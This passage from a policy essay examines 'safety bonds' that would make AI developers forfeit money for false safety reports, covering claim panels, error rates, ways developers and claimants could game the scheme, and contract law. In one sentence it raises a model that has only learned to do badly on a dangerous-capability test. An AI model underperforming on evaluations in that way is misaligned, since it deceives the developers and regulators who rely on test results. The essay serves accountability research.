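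Supporters of dispute boards commonly say that well over 90 per cent of disputes end at the board, without arbitration or a lawsuit. The evidence for such figures is thin. *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) traces the research back to early American studies, and Glover was president of a foundation that promotes the boards. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Dispute Boards*, the former judge Sir Vivian Ramsey said that information had been mostly anecdotal until King's College London published a worldwide survey in December 2024. Many American boards only make recommendations, so the parties may deserve as much credit as the board for a later settlement.

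A party that wins a board's decision can wait years to be paid. In November 2008 a board awarded a contractor about $17 million in a dispute over an Indonesian gas pipeline. The customer refused to pay, and Singapore's highest court did not finally uphold an order for payment until 2015. A safety bond avoids this problem because it arranges, before any dispute begins, for a bank, surety or trustee to pay.

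A standing board could also prevent some disputes. If it met the developer every three months, it could approve a replacement for an outdated evaluation, or say before a release how it would interpret an unclear promise. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI and its critics argued about the wording after the model was out. But board members who spend two years talking to the developer's staff may come to see things as the staff do, so people who give such advice should not also judge claims about it.

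### Could software take the money?

The blockchain network Ethereum already confiscates deposits without a human judge. People who help run the network, called *validators*, each deposit at least 32 ether, its currency, and sign messages about which block of transactions comes next. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks for the same time slot, the two signatures prove the fault. Anyone who finds them can submit them, and the software then removes part of the deposit and expels the validator. The penalty grows if many validators commit the same fault at about the same time, since that looks more like an attack.

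Ethereum can penalise validators automatically because the whole offence consists of signed data that the software can read. A few breaches of a safety bond could be detected in nearly the same way. If the trustee's log holds fourteen runs and a machine-readable report lists ten, a program could spot the difference within seconds. But it could not determine whether an employee's private records were genuine, or whether a run was invalid because someone had given the model the wrong tools. Most Ethereum penalties appear to have hit operators who accidentally ran the same validator on two machines. It would be harsh to take $200 million from a developer for a mistake like that without giving it a chance to explain. Software should therefore flag possible breaches and freeze the money, but people should decide whether it is forfeited.

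Some online systems try to settle disputed facts by a vote of people who have money at stake. The prediction market Polymarket uses one called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond. If others dispute the answer, holders of UMA's tokens vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters in the minority lose a little of their stake. This rewards voters for predicting the majority, so it encourages them to vote truthfully only if they expect the others to do the same.

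In March 2025, token holders voted to settle about $7 million in Polymarket bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. They chose "yes", although there was no deal. One holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the total. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but gave no refunds. A safety bond would be a more tempting target. If all the voting tokens together were worth less than a developer's $200 million bond, the developer could buy the verdict for less than it stood to lose.

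### Who chooses the judges, and who pays them?

When the parties to a British building dispute cannot agree on an adjudicator, a professional body normally picks one. On a dispute board, each side usually proposes a member, both help choose a chair, and they split the cost. A safety bond can't simply copy this, because no claimant exists when the developer signs it. The developer would also be a party to every later claim, while an employee would probably appear only once, so an adjudicator who wanted more work would have a reason to favor the developer.

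American lawmakers have spent 2026 arguing over a closely related problem. In an August commentary, Fortune objected that the companies building the models also decide what counts as passing a safety test. One remedy is to license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that would assess developers' safety work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that several of these bodies compete to certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

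LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier, giving the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. LawAI would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments, though insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers and where Ball is a fellow, stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Revocation is a real threat, but it depends on somebody discovering the bad work, which could take years if a developer has hidden test results. Meanwhile, a verifier serving six developers of equal size would lose a sixth of its income by offending one.

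Khan (2026), by contrast, argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that because there are only about five frontier labs to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date for its entry into the statute book. LawAI, however, wrote that the bill had failed. The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The version LawAI described would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards, but the final law does not include that shield.

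The law California passed is modest. A state agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A developer can still shop around for a verifier it expects to be friendly. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under these standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

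The FRONTIER Act, which has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would go further. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier. This would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to check the findings.

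These protections are useful, but the developer would still hire the verifier. The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason for them to be careful. Its fines would be much heavier than California's, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a court counted every day, a developer that knowingly published a false report and left it up for 200 days might owe $200 million, the same as under the bond. But the bill would override SB 53 and similar state laws.

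A bond can require the developer to pay the judges without letting it choose them. Before the bond takes effect, an outside appointing body could make a list of fifteen potential judges, with the beneficiary's approval. The developer could object to anyone with a conflict of interest but could not add names. For each claim, the appointing body would choose three people from the list by lot. The developer would pay a fixed yearly sum into a fund for the judges' fees. Those fees would be the same whoever won, and nobody could serve a second term.

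Finding fifteen suitable people might be the hardest part. Nine British bodies have 791 names on their lists of construction adjudicators, though many people are on several lists. Most people who can read an AI test log have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. But the panel needs only one such specialist to judge the claim about the four runs. A retired judge could chair it, and the third member could be a statistician or an auditor from another industry.

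### How often would the panel get it wrong?

Suppose people file 100 claims, ten of them true. The panel upholds 80 per cent of the true claims and only 5 per cent of the false ones. It then orders eight forfeitures correctly and 4.5 wrongly (5 per cent of 90), so 36 per cent of its 12.5 forfeitures are errors.

The share is so high because there are nine false claims for every true one. If half of the 100 claims were true, the same panel would order 40 forfeitures correctly and 2.5 wrongly, so about 6 per cent of its forfeitures would be wrong. A large reward can therefore make the panel's verdicts less reliable by attracting more weak claims, even if the panel is as careful as before.

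The panel could demand stronger proof. The table shows what might happen to the original 100 claims under three standards of proof, using invented rates for each.

| Standard of proof | True claims upheld | False claims upheld | Correct forfeitures | Wrong forfeitures | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 15% | 9 | 13.5 | 60% |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
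| Stricter | 60% | 1% | 6 | 0.9 | 13% |

The stricter standard removes four-fifths of the wrong forfeitures but lets two more guilty developers keep their money, which weakens deterrence. In the earlier calculation, if claimants won 60% of the time instead of 80%, the chance of proving a breach would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19, and the forfeiture needed to deter a $400 million gain would rise from $1.6 billion to about $2.1 billion.

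A second hearing may be a better way to reduce errors. Suppose arbitrators on appeal reverse two-thirds of the wrong forfeitures and a tenth of the correct ones. That leaves 7.2 correct forfeitures and 1.5 wrong ones, an error rate of 17 per cent. This is nearly as low as under the stricter standard, and it catches more of the developers who broke their promises. An appeal works only if the arbitrators look at the evidence afresh, because they will repeat the panel's mistakes if they defer to it.

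The standard of proof can also vary with the accusation. A claimant who alleges a mismatch between the log and the report should only have to show that the claim is more likely true than not, because the evidence is mostly documents and the panel has little to guess about. If the claimant seeks the larger forfeiture by alleging that the developer knew about the mismatch, the panel could require what American courts call "clear and convincing" evidence. Once a claimant has proved a mismatch, the developer should have to prove any exception it relies on, since it holds the records.

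### One claim from filing to payment

In the ninth month of the bond, the employee files a claim that identifies the reporting promise and lists the four missing runs, with copies of the logs attached. The employee also pays a deposit of $10,000, which the panel's office can waive for someone who can't afford it. The trustee freezes $200 million of the bond until the case is over.

A deposit can do little to deter someone who files a false claim in the hope of a large reward. With a reward of $30 million and a 5 per cent chance of fooling the panel, a false claim is worth $1.5 million on average. The deposit would have to be almost $1.6 million to make filing one unprofitable, and few honest employees could pay that. A small deposit can still discourage people who file in bulk. The two people who sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in one year would have needed $120 million for deposits of $10,000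 each. The office should return the deposit to any claimant whose case was reasonable, even if they lose.

In the first week, a lawyer outside the panel screens the claim, checking only whether the alleged facts would be a trigger if true and whether at least one document supports them. Screening mainly saves time and money. If it removes 60 of the 90 false claims, but the panel would have rejected all 60 anyway, the number of wrong forfeitures stays at 4.5.

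This claim passes, and the appointing body draws three names for the panel. The trustee sends the panel its log of the developer's tests. The developer must open its own records too, but it can require the panel to read them in a secure room and forbid copying, much as the FRONTIER Act would allow with auditors. The panel needs the time, model version and score of each run, but not the test questions about biological weapons.

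The developer will probably want to black out parts of the records. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would let developers withhold sensitive material from their public reports but names no one to settle disputes about it. In the scheme described here, the panel would read the full text and decide within three days whether the redactions stand. The FRONTIER Act would give the government 30 days to rule on a disputed redaction in a public report, but a limit that long would use up most of the panel's six weeks. If the developer refuses to produce a record, the panel may assume that the record supports the claim.

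Fairness also requires the panel to let the developer answer any document used to decide the case, but showing the developer the employee's copies might reveal who made them. The panel can largely avoid this problem by using the trustee's log, which contains the same runs and does not identify the employee. If the runs were missing from that log, the employee would have to choose between staying anonymous and using the best evidence.

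The developer has two weeks to answer. It says the four runs were invalid because the model had the wrong tools, but this defence fails because the published report did not list those runs as excluded.

On day 42 the panel upholds the claim, gives its reasons and publishes a version without the sensitive details. The developer must correct its safety report straight away, since customers are still relying on it. The bank receives the signed decision and pays the $200 million into an escrow account about a week later. A British builder gets its money at once because it could go out of business while waiting, but nobody here needs the whole $200 million that urgently, and money paid out may be impossible to recover, as in the *Bouygues* case. The employee may have lost a job, however, so the panel could release $500,000 of the reward early, which the employee would keep unless the evidence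 turns out to be forged.

The developer has 28 days from the decision to appeal. If it does, three arbitrators who are not on the panel's list hear the case from the start and must finish within six months. The bond would commit the developer to accept their ruling instead of a jury's, and courts could normally set it aside only for something like corruption or a seriously unfair hearing. The case would then end about nine months after the employee filed, still within the bond's two years. If the arbitrators agree with the panel, the escrow agent pays the employee the rest of the $30 million and splits the remaining money between the fund and the costs. If they disagree with the panel, the agent returns the $200 million with interest to whoever put it up.

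## How could developers, claimants and guarantors game the scheme?

In the example, the employee had honest evidence and the developer had only a poor excuse. With $200 million at stake, both sides would have good reason to prepare better. A developer can arrange its promises, records and corporate structure before anyone files a claim, and some claimants will care more about the reward than about whether their claims are true.

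### Promising less

A developer that writes its own bond can avoid forfeiting it by promising very little. It could change "will run the evaluations in Schedule A" to "will run appropriate evaluations", or leave out a promise it expects to break. This can happen without bad faith, because a company's lawyers will try to remove precise wording from any document that could cost it money.

Anthropic loosened its commitments without any money at stake. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions between then and July 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Instead,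 it promised to argue that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define evaluations for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

Version 3, of February 2026, went much further. Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a dangerous model regardless of what its competitors do. It now commits to a delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its closest competitors all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Its other safety plans are mostly "public goals" on which it grades its own progress.

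Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It could have made compliance easy by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

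Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the commitments Anthropic abandoned, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. Anyone who relied on it has a fair complaint. But Anthropic announced the change openly, and some of its remaining promises are precise enough to back with a bond. For example, it must publish each new version of the policy by the day that version takes effect and show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees.

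The best protection against weak promises is to have someone other than the developer write them. A government buyer or a group of insurers could publish a standard list of promises and give benefits only to developers that post bonds on all of them. A developer could still leave the scheme when the two years ended.

### Deciding that the model is safe enough

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how the old policy distorted the company's judgment of its own models. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to protect it from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought such models could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause, potentially of years, which he thought would badly damage Anthropic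 and do the public little good. The people assessing each model therefore knew that one possible answer would seriously harm the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes the same incentive and warns that it could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in revenue has bonded the safeguards promise. It needs three months to build the prescribed safeguards, and the delay would cost it $1.25 billion in sales. It has three options. It can admit that the model crossed the threshold and accept the delay, admit it and release the model anyway, risking the $1 billion bond, or conclude that the model fell just short and lose nothing. A larger bond discourages only the open breach, so it makes concluding that the model fell short more attractive.

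An outside evaluator could run the deciding test. The developer could also apply the safeguards without settling the question, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that after nine months and a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Applying safeguards as a precaution works only when they are practical. Karnofsky credits the old policy with much better defences against jailbreaks, and concludes that the best targets are "ambitious but achievable". A bond should probably leave out safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

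### Changing the rules just before release

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic explained that the danger came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The explanation is plausible, and Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. But outsiders had little time to judge whether Anthropic was fixing a flaw in the standard or just making it easier to meet.

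A developer could not alter a bond's promises by rewriting its framework. The bond could also apply any agreed change only to models released at least 90 days after the developer published the change, though this would delay useful corrections too. A developer that plans ahead could still loosen a rule 90 days before it needs to, but critics would have time to object.

### Leaving no record

A developer could avoid the risk of misreporting a test by never running it. The example's list of evaluations prevents this for known risks, but a manager could still refuse to fund a test outside the list, or tell researchers to discuss their worries by phone to avoid creating a written record. Google, for example, let many internal chats disappear after 24 hours by default, and in 2023 a federal judge found that it had failed to preserve chats it should have kept for an antitrust case.

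The developer could also rehearse by running the biological evaluation on a nearly finished version, retraining the model after a bad result, and starting the official runs only when it expected a pass. This is good safety work if the retraining removed the dangerous ability, but the published score would be misleading if the model had only learned to do badly on the test. The log should therefore cover every version from the same training run, and the report should list the rehearsals.

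A bond cannot make a company look for dangers that nobody has listed. It would help if the outside evaluator chose a few tests of its own for each release, without telling the developer in advance.

### Paying and carrying on

In the late 1990s, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer might similarly treat forfeiting $250 million as the price of halving the evaluator's time with a model.

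The day-care fines were only a few dollars, so a much larger forfeiture may not have the same effect. Still, the bond should state that paying does not end the obligation. The developer would also have to let the evaluator finish, announce that it had broken its promise, and forfeit more for each week of delay. These terms would not stop a developer that expects to gain more from one release than the whole bond is worth.

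### Moving the work elsewhere

The developer could give a new model to a sister company that has not signed the bond. Boyd's review of environmental rules found that polluters have long put risky work into companies with few assets. The parent company should sign the bond, and the promises should apply to any model that the group trains or that others build from the group's weights. An independent partner is harder to cover. The developer could promise to license its weights only to companies that accept the same terms, but former employees could still use what they know to found a start-up that has posted no bond.

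### Buying silence

If the employee has a four in five chance of winning, filing the claim would on average earn the employee $24 million and cost the developer $160 million. A secret payment between those sums would leave both better off, at the expense of the fund for outside testing. The developer could offer it as severance pay, or the employee could demand it in exchange for not filing.

Employers have tried the first approach. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid the SEC a $10 million penalty after requiring about 400 departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, or else lose their deferred pay.

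England's *common informers*, private people who brought *qui tam* suits, show how claimants can game such a scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* traces the practice to 695, when a king of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who reported a person for working on the Sabbath. Informers learned that they could make money by threatening to sue as well as by suing, and in 1576 Parliament barred them from settling without a court's consent.

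The problem lasted for nearly four more centuries. In 1944 the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, agreed that informers' activities "sometimes come very near to blackmail" (Hansard, 1944). Parliament abolished the procedure in 1951. The bill's sponsor, Lionel Heald, said it had produced "a very mean form of blackmail" (Hansard, 1951). Beck (2000), in *The False Claims Act and the English Eradication of Qui Tam Legislation*, argues that the conflict of interest is inherent, because an informer's profit often depends on something other than the public good.

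Paying someone to stay silent should itself trigger the bond's largest forfeiture. Buying silence is also harder when many people know what the developer is hiding. Even if the developer has paid off everyone else, the last person can still file a claim and expect $24 million, so each will want at least that much. Silencing seven people would cost at least $168 million, more than the developer expects to lose. If only two people know, a secret deal could still work.

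Paying the whole forfeiture to the claimant, as in Hanson's system, would make a profitable deal impossible, but it would also lead to more weak claims.

### Claims filed for a settlement

A weak claim can be valuable to a claimant if the developer would rather pay than fight it. If the false claim described earlier had a 5 per cent chance of success, it would cost the developer $10 million on average, before legal fees.

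California has faced this problem for decades under Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. If public prosecutors do not act within 60 days of a notice of an alleged violation, a private person can sue for penalties of up to $2,500 a day per violation.

National Law Review's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026) reports more than 5,000 private notices in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 by the middle of 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Proposition 65* (2025) reports about $26 million from some 890 settlements in 2022 and $101 million from some 1,300 in 2024, an increase in the average settlement from about $30,000 to $78,000. The Chamber lobbies against Proposition 65 suits, but its settlement figures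 come from the state's Attorney General.

National Law Review reports that a plaintiff in one case over lead asked for $200,000 in legal fees. The Attorney General objected that the same lawyers had sent well over 300 similar notices since 2020 and collected at least $7.08 million, and the court refused to approve the settlement. In a separate case about Bumble Bee's products, the Attorney General argued that the settlement let exposure to the chemical rise without a warning, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026).

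The suits have also done some good. The Attorney General credits enforcement of the law with reducing lead and other toxins in food, children's jewellery and other products. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) says that many suits seek quick settlements with ample fees but involve real violations.

California already requires private enforcers to certify, with evidence, that a claim has merit. This hasn't stopped the questionable settlements, so initial screening of claims under a bond would not be enough either. AB 2577, which became law on 27 September according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), addresses the settlements themselves. In the version the Senate committee analysed, a judge must find that a settlement benefits the public, and can reconsider the lawyers' fees while approving the rest.

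A stricter bond could ban all private payments and require the panel to approve any settlement, with the money divided in the usual shares. A claimant who settled for $10 million would then get only $1.5 million to $3 million.

The panel could also keep a register of people who repeatedly file bad claims. California plans something similar for workplace suits, but CalChamber (2026) complains that the plan's "non-compliant" label applies to individual lawyers and not directly to their firms. A firm could presumably file its next claim under another lawyer's name, so a register should cover firms and funders too. The developer would still pay to defend itself against each new filer's first weak claim.

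### Letting a breach grow, or causing one

If the forfeiture rises each week, an employee may earn more by waiting to report a breach. Paying claimants for each offence gives them a similar reason to wait. In 1931 Millie Orpen, a solicitor's clerk, sued a British cinema company as a common informer for opening on Sundays. She claimed £200 for each performance, and the court awarded her £5,000.

The SEC reduces whistleblower awards for unreasonable delay. A bond's terms could base the reward on the forfeiture due 30 days after the claimant had enough evidence to file, but the panel would often have to guess when the claimant had enough. The risk that a colleague will file first would probably discourage delay more effectively.

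Some claimants might cause the breach they report. From the 1690s England paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and professional *thief-takers* lived off the rewards. In 1754 a constable exposed a London gang that had lured young men into robberies, and made up other robberies, so that its members could testify and collect the reward. One man they accused, Joshua Kidden, had already been hanged for a robbery that never took place. An employee who prepares the safety report could delete four runs and then report the omission to claim the bounty.

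The bond's terms should deny a reward to anyone who planned the breach, and cancel the forfeiture if the developer proves that someone sabotaged it and that it had reasonable checks in place. But this would tempt developers to accuse every claimant of sabotage, so an unsupported accusation should count as retaliation.

A developer that expects exposure could have a friend file first and return the $30 million reward, which would cut the forfeiture by 15 per cent. The friend might instead block a better claim by filing a weak one and losing. English offenders used this trick so often that Parliament legislated against it under Henry VII, allowing an honest informer to sue despite an earlier collusive case. The panel should reopen a failed claim when new evidence appears, hear competing claims together and require claimants to swear that they have no deal with the developer. A well-hidden deal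 would still succeed, which is another reason to keep the claimant's share fairly small.

### Guarantors who don't look and rivals who do

In the earlier example, the careless but rich developer had a 20 per cent chance of forfeiture, but the surety's expected loss was only $2 million a year. If a $3 million inspection halved the risk of forfeiture, it would save the surety only $1 million. A surety competing for business would skip the inspection and cut its premium.

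If the bond barred the surety from recovering the first 5 per cent of any forfeiture from the developer, the inspection would save the surety almost $6 million and be worth doing. The developer would still lose $950 million of a $1 billion forfeiture, but it would pay a higher premium, and the law may forbid insuring even 5 per cent of the loss from a deliberate breach.

A surety might also refuse to pay because the developer lied in its application. Many developers that forfeit a bond will have lied about something, so the bond must bar the surety from using this defence against the beneficiary.

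Rivals and investors might file claims for reasons unrelated to the reward. In 2015 the hedge-fund manager Kyle Bass challenged more than 30 drug patents while betting that the companies' shares would fall. The US patent office decided that his profit motive alone was not a reason to dismiss the challenges. A claim that freezes $200 million during a share sale could be just as useful to a speculator, and a rival might file one to delay a release or see the test logs.

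The panel should keep claims confidential until they pass the initial screening, make claimants disclose their funders and investments, and pay no reward to competitors or speculators. It should still consider evidence from these groups, since a rival may be one of the few outsiders able to recognise a suspicious test result. A rival could get around these rules by passing its evidence to a watchdog group, but that does little harm if the evidence is sound.

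### Should a confession cost less?

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the admission is still on its policy page (Anthropic 2026). Outsiders would have struggled to find either problem. If Anthropic had bonded the deadline at $10 million, disclosing the delay would have cost it that amount, giving it a strong reason to stay silent.

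A discount for self-reporting could encourage developers to admit errors. Suppose the developer discovers the four missing runs after the free correction period has ended. If it sees a 25 per cent chance of exposure and would forfeit $200 million, it expects to lose $50 million on average by staying silent. It will confess only if the reduced forfeiture is lower than that, say $40 million, a fifth of the full amount. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that such a discount need not weaken deterrence much, because an offender who confesses pays about what it expected to lose anyway. But a developer that puts its chance of exposure at 10 per cent will expect to lose only $20 million by staying silent, so it will not confess.

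The best evidence for leniency comes from price-fixing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity from prosecution to the first qualifying cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the policy raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut cartel formation by 59 per cent. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend heavily on his model.

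Cartel members confess partly because another member might do it first. A developer has no partner in a false report, but employees who could each earn $30 million by exposing it would put the developer under similar pressure. Self-reporting discounts would therefore work much better alongside rewards for employees.

Leniency for self-reporting has a less encouraging record in environmental enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and meets certain other conditions. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies mostly used the policy to report minor violations. Similarly, if developers forfeited less of their bond for violations they reported themselves, they might often admit to filing incident reports late but rarely to hiding test runs.

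Aviation offers a better model for small errors. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Similarly, a developer could forfeit nothing for an unintentional procedural error that it reports within ten days of finding it. For more serious breaches, it could forfeit a fifth of the usual amount if it confesses before anyone files a claim. The discount should cover deliberate breaches, so that a new chief executive who discovers a predecessor's lie has a reason to reveal it. The developer would also have to give up what it gained, for instance by withdrawing the model until it had repeated the tests, so that it could not profit by planning a breach and then confessing.

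A discount can encourage a developer to admit a breach, but many of the doubts worth disclosing don't breach any promise. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's new risk reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion carries no excessive penalty. A bond should therefore never charge a developer for concluding that its model is dangerous or its safeguards are weak, only for concealing the evidence. Even then, lawyers would read every draft with the $200 million in mind, and the frankest doubts about the developer's own tests would be among the first sentences they tried to cut.

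## Would the law allow it?

The developer in the example can sign a contract to forfeit $200 million for a false report, but an American court might refuse to make it pay more than the losses the report caused. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by requiring the bond by statute, though the statute would have to satisfy constitutional limits that hardly affect private contracts. A government could also require a bond from any developer that wants to sell to it.

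### The rule against penalties

English courts developed the *penalty rule* to deal with *penal bonds*, which were very like safety bonds. In a penal bond, a person promised under seal to pay a fixed sum, and the promise lapsed if they did something else, such as repay a loan. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) explains that by the early sixteenth century people were using these bonds to secure many kinds of promise. The holder could sue for the fixed sum without proving any loss, so the parties could set it far above the likely loss, and the common-law courts enforced the bond as written. The courts of equity, which could soften harsh legal rules, treated the sum only as security for the underlying promise. They stopped the holder from collecting it if the other side paid the actual damages, interest and costs. After statutes of 1696 and 1705,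 the common-law courts gradually adopted this approach, and by the end of the eighteenth century they required the holder to prove damages.

American courts inherited the rule. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law, allows parties in section 356 to fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Under the section's separate rule for bonds, a penalty is unenforceable "to the extent that the amount exceeds the loss" from the broken condition. If the only provable loss from the four missing runs were the $5 million cost of repeating the tests, a court that followed this wording would refuse to enforce the other $195 million.

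California law, which matters because several frontier developers are based there, is slightly more favorable to claimants. Outside consumer contracts, the state's Civil Code upholds an agreed sum unless the challenger shows it was unreasonable when the parties signed. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. A sum chosen to cancel out the developer's gain might fail that test.

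### Whose loss would the money cover?

The closest American precedent is the New York Court of Appeals' *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* (1974). Property developers had finished six apartment buildings and still had six to build. Before the city would let anyone live in the finished ones, it made the developers post a $100,000 bond and agree to pay $200 for each day the rest were late. When the rest were more than 500 days late, the city claimed the whole bond.

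The city said the delay had taken up inspectors' time, reduced its tax revenue and left the site in breach of the city's height limits. The court found these harms minimal, speculative or impossible to measure in money, and refused to enforce the bond. It also feared that officials could abuse such bonds, because a developer with finished buildings that nobody may occupy has no bargaining power.

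An AI developer that has expensive lawyers and volunteers a bond with no permit at stake needs much less protection. But the penalty rule is a matter of public policy, so the developer cannot waive it. And the fund for outside testing would have an even weaker claim to compensation than the city did, since it would lose nothing if the developer hid four test runs.

The bond could instead name a beneficiary that a false safety report could harm, such as a hospital group that chose the model because of the report. The hospitals might have to suspend the model, pay for new tests and switch suppliers. American courts are most willing to accept an agreed sum when costs are real but hard to predict, as these are. But one customer's costs would rarely reach $200 million.

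### A more generous test in England

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court loosened the English rule in two cases it heard together. Talal Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and agreed that if he competed with it, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and have to sell his other shares cheaply. Barry Beavis had overstayed a two-hour free parking limit by almost an hour and received an £85 charge. The court upheld the terms in both cases.

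Davies and Curtain (2015), in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis*, describe the new test. A term is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion" to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. That interest can be something other than compensation. In the parking case, according to a summary from Blackstone Chambers, the operator's interest in charging people who overstayed went beyond recovering a loss. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) adds that the court would start with a strong presumption in favour of terms negotiated between well-advised parties of similar bargaining power.

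A safety bond has a good chance of passing this test. A fund set up to check developers' claims has a clear interest in accurate reports, and $200 million is not out of all proportion when the developer could gain $400 million from a false one. But the interest must belong to the beneficiary, so a charity with no connection to AI would find it harder to show an interest in whether the developer had run ten tests or fourteen.

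The developer and the fund could choose English law and send all disputes to arbitration. American courts usually confirm arbitrators' awards and do not normally set one aside for a mistake about contract law. A judge could still refuse to confirm an award on grounds of public policy, but that exception is narrow. For a private bond of this size, this is probably safer than having an American court apply American law.

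### Can clever drafting avoid the rule?

English law applies the penalty rule only to the consequences of breaking a contract. If the bond did not oblige the developer to report every run, but only to pay $200 million if it left any out, the payment would be a *conditional primary obligation*, which cannot be a penalty. Judges look at the substance of a term as well as its wording, so this approach might fail if everyone plainly understood the developer to have promised complete reports. Another drawback is that the developer would have a contractual right to omit results as long as it paid, like the parents in the day-care study who paid to collect their children late.

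Posting cash does not avoid the rule either. The UK Supreme Court notes that a deposit can be a penalty if it secures performance and the other side keeps it after a breach. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), which it cites, a seller of land in Jamaica had to return a 25 per cent deposit because it was well above the customary 10 per cent. With an on-demand guarantee, the developer could sue afterwards to recover any amount above the beneficiary's loss. Sending the forfeited money to a third party does not help much, because the English test is based on the detriment to the party in breach, which is $200 million whoever receives it.

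A trust is more promising. The developer would give $1 billion to a trustee, with instructions to return it after two years, minus any amount that the panel had directed to a charity for safety testing. The developer would not have promised anyone to run the tests, so there would be no breach of contract to punish. The trust deed would have to be irrevocable, and the charity's purposes would have to be legally charitable. Courts don't appear to have ruled on a trust like this, and a court might decide that it was in effect a penal bond.

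The employee's reward is the easiest part to defend, because courts have long enforced public offers of rewards. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. Mrs Carlill did, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. In *Barnes v. Treece* (1976), an executive of a company that distributed gambling boards told Washington State's gambling commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked board. A man produced two, and the court enforced the offer.

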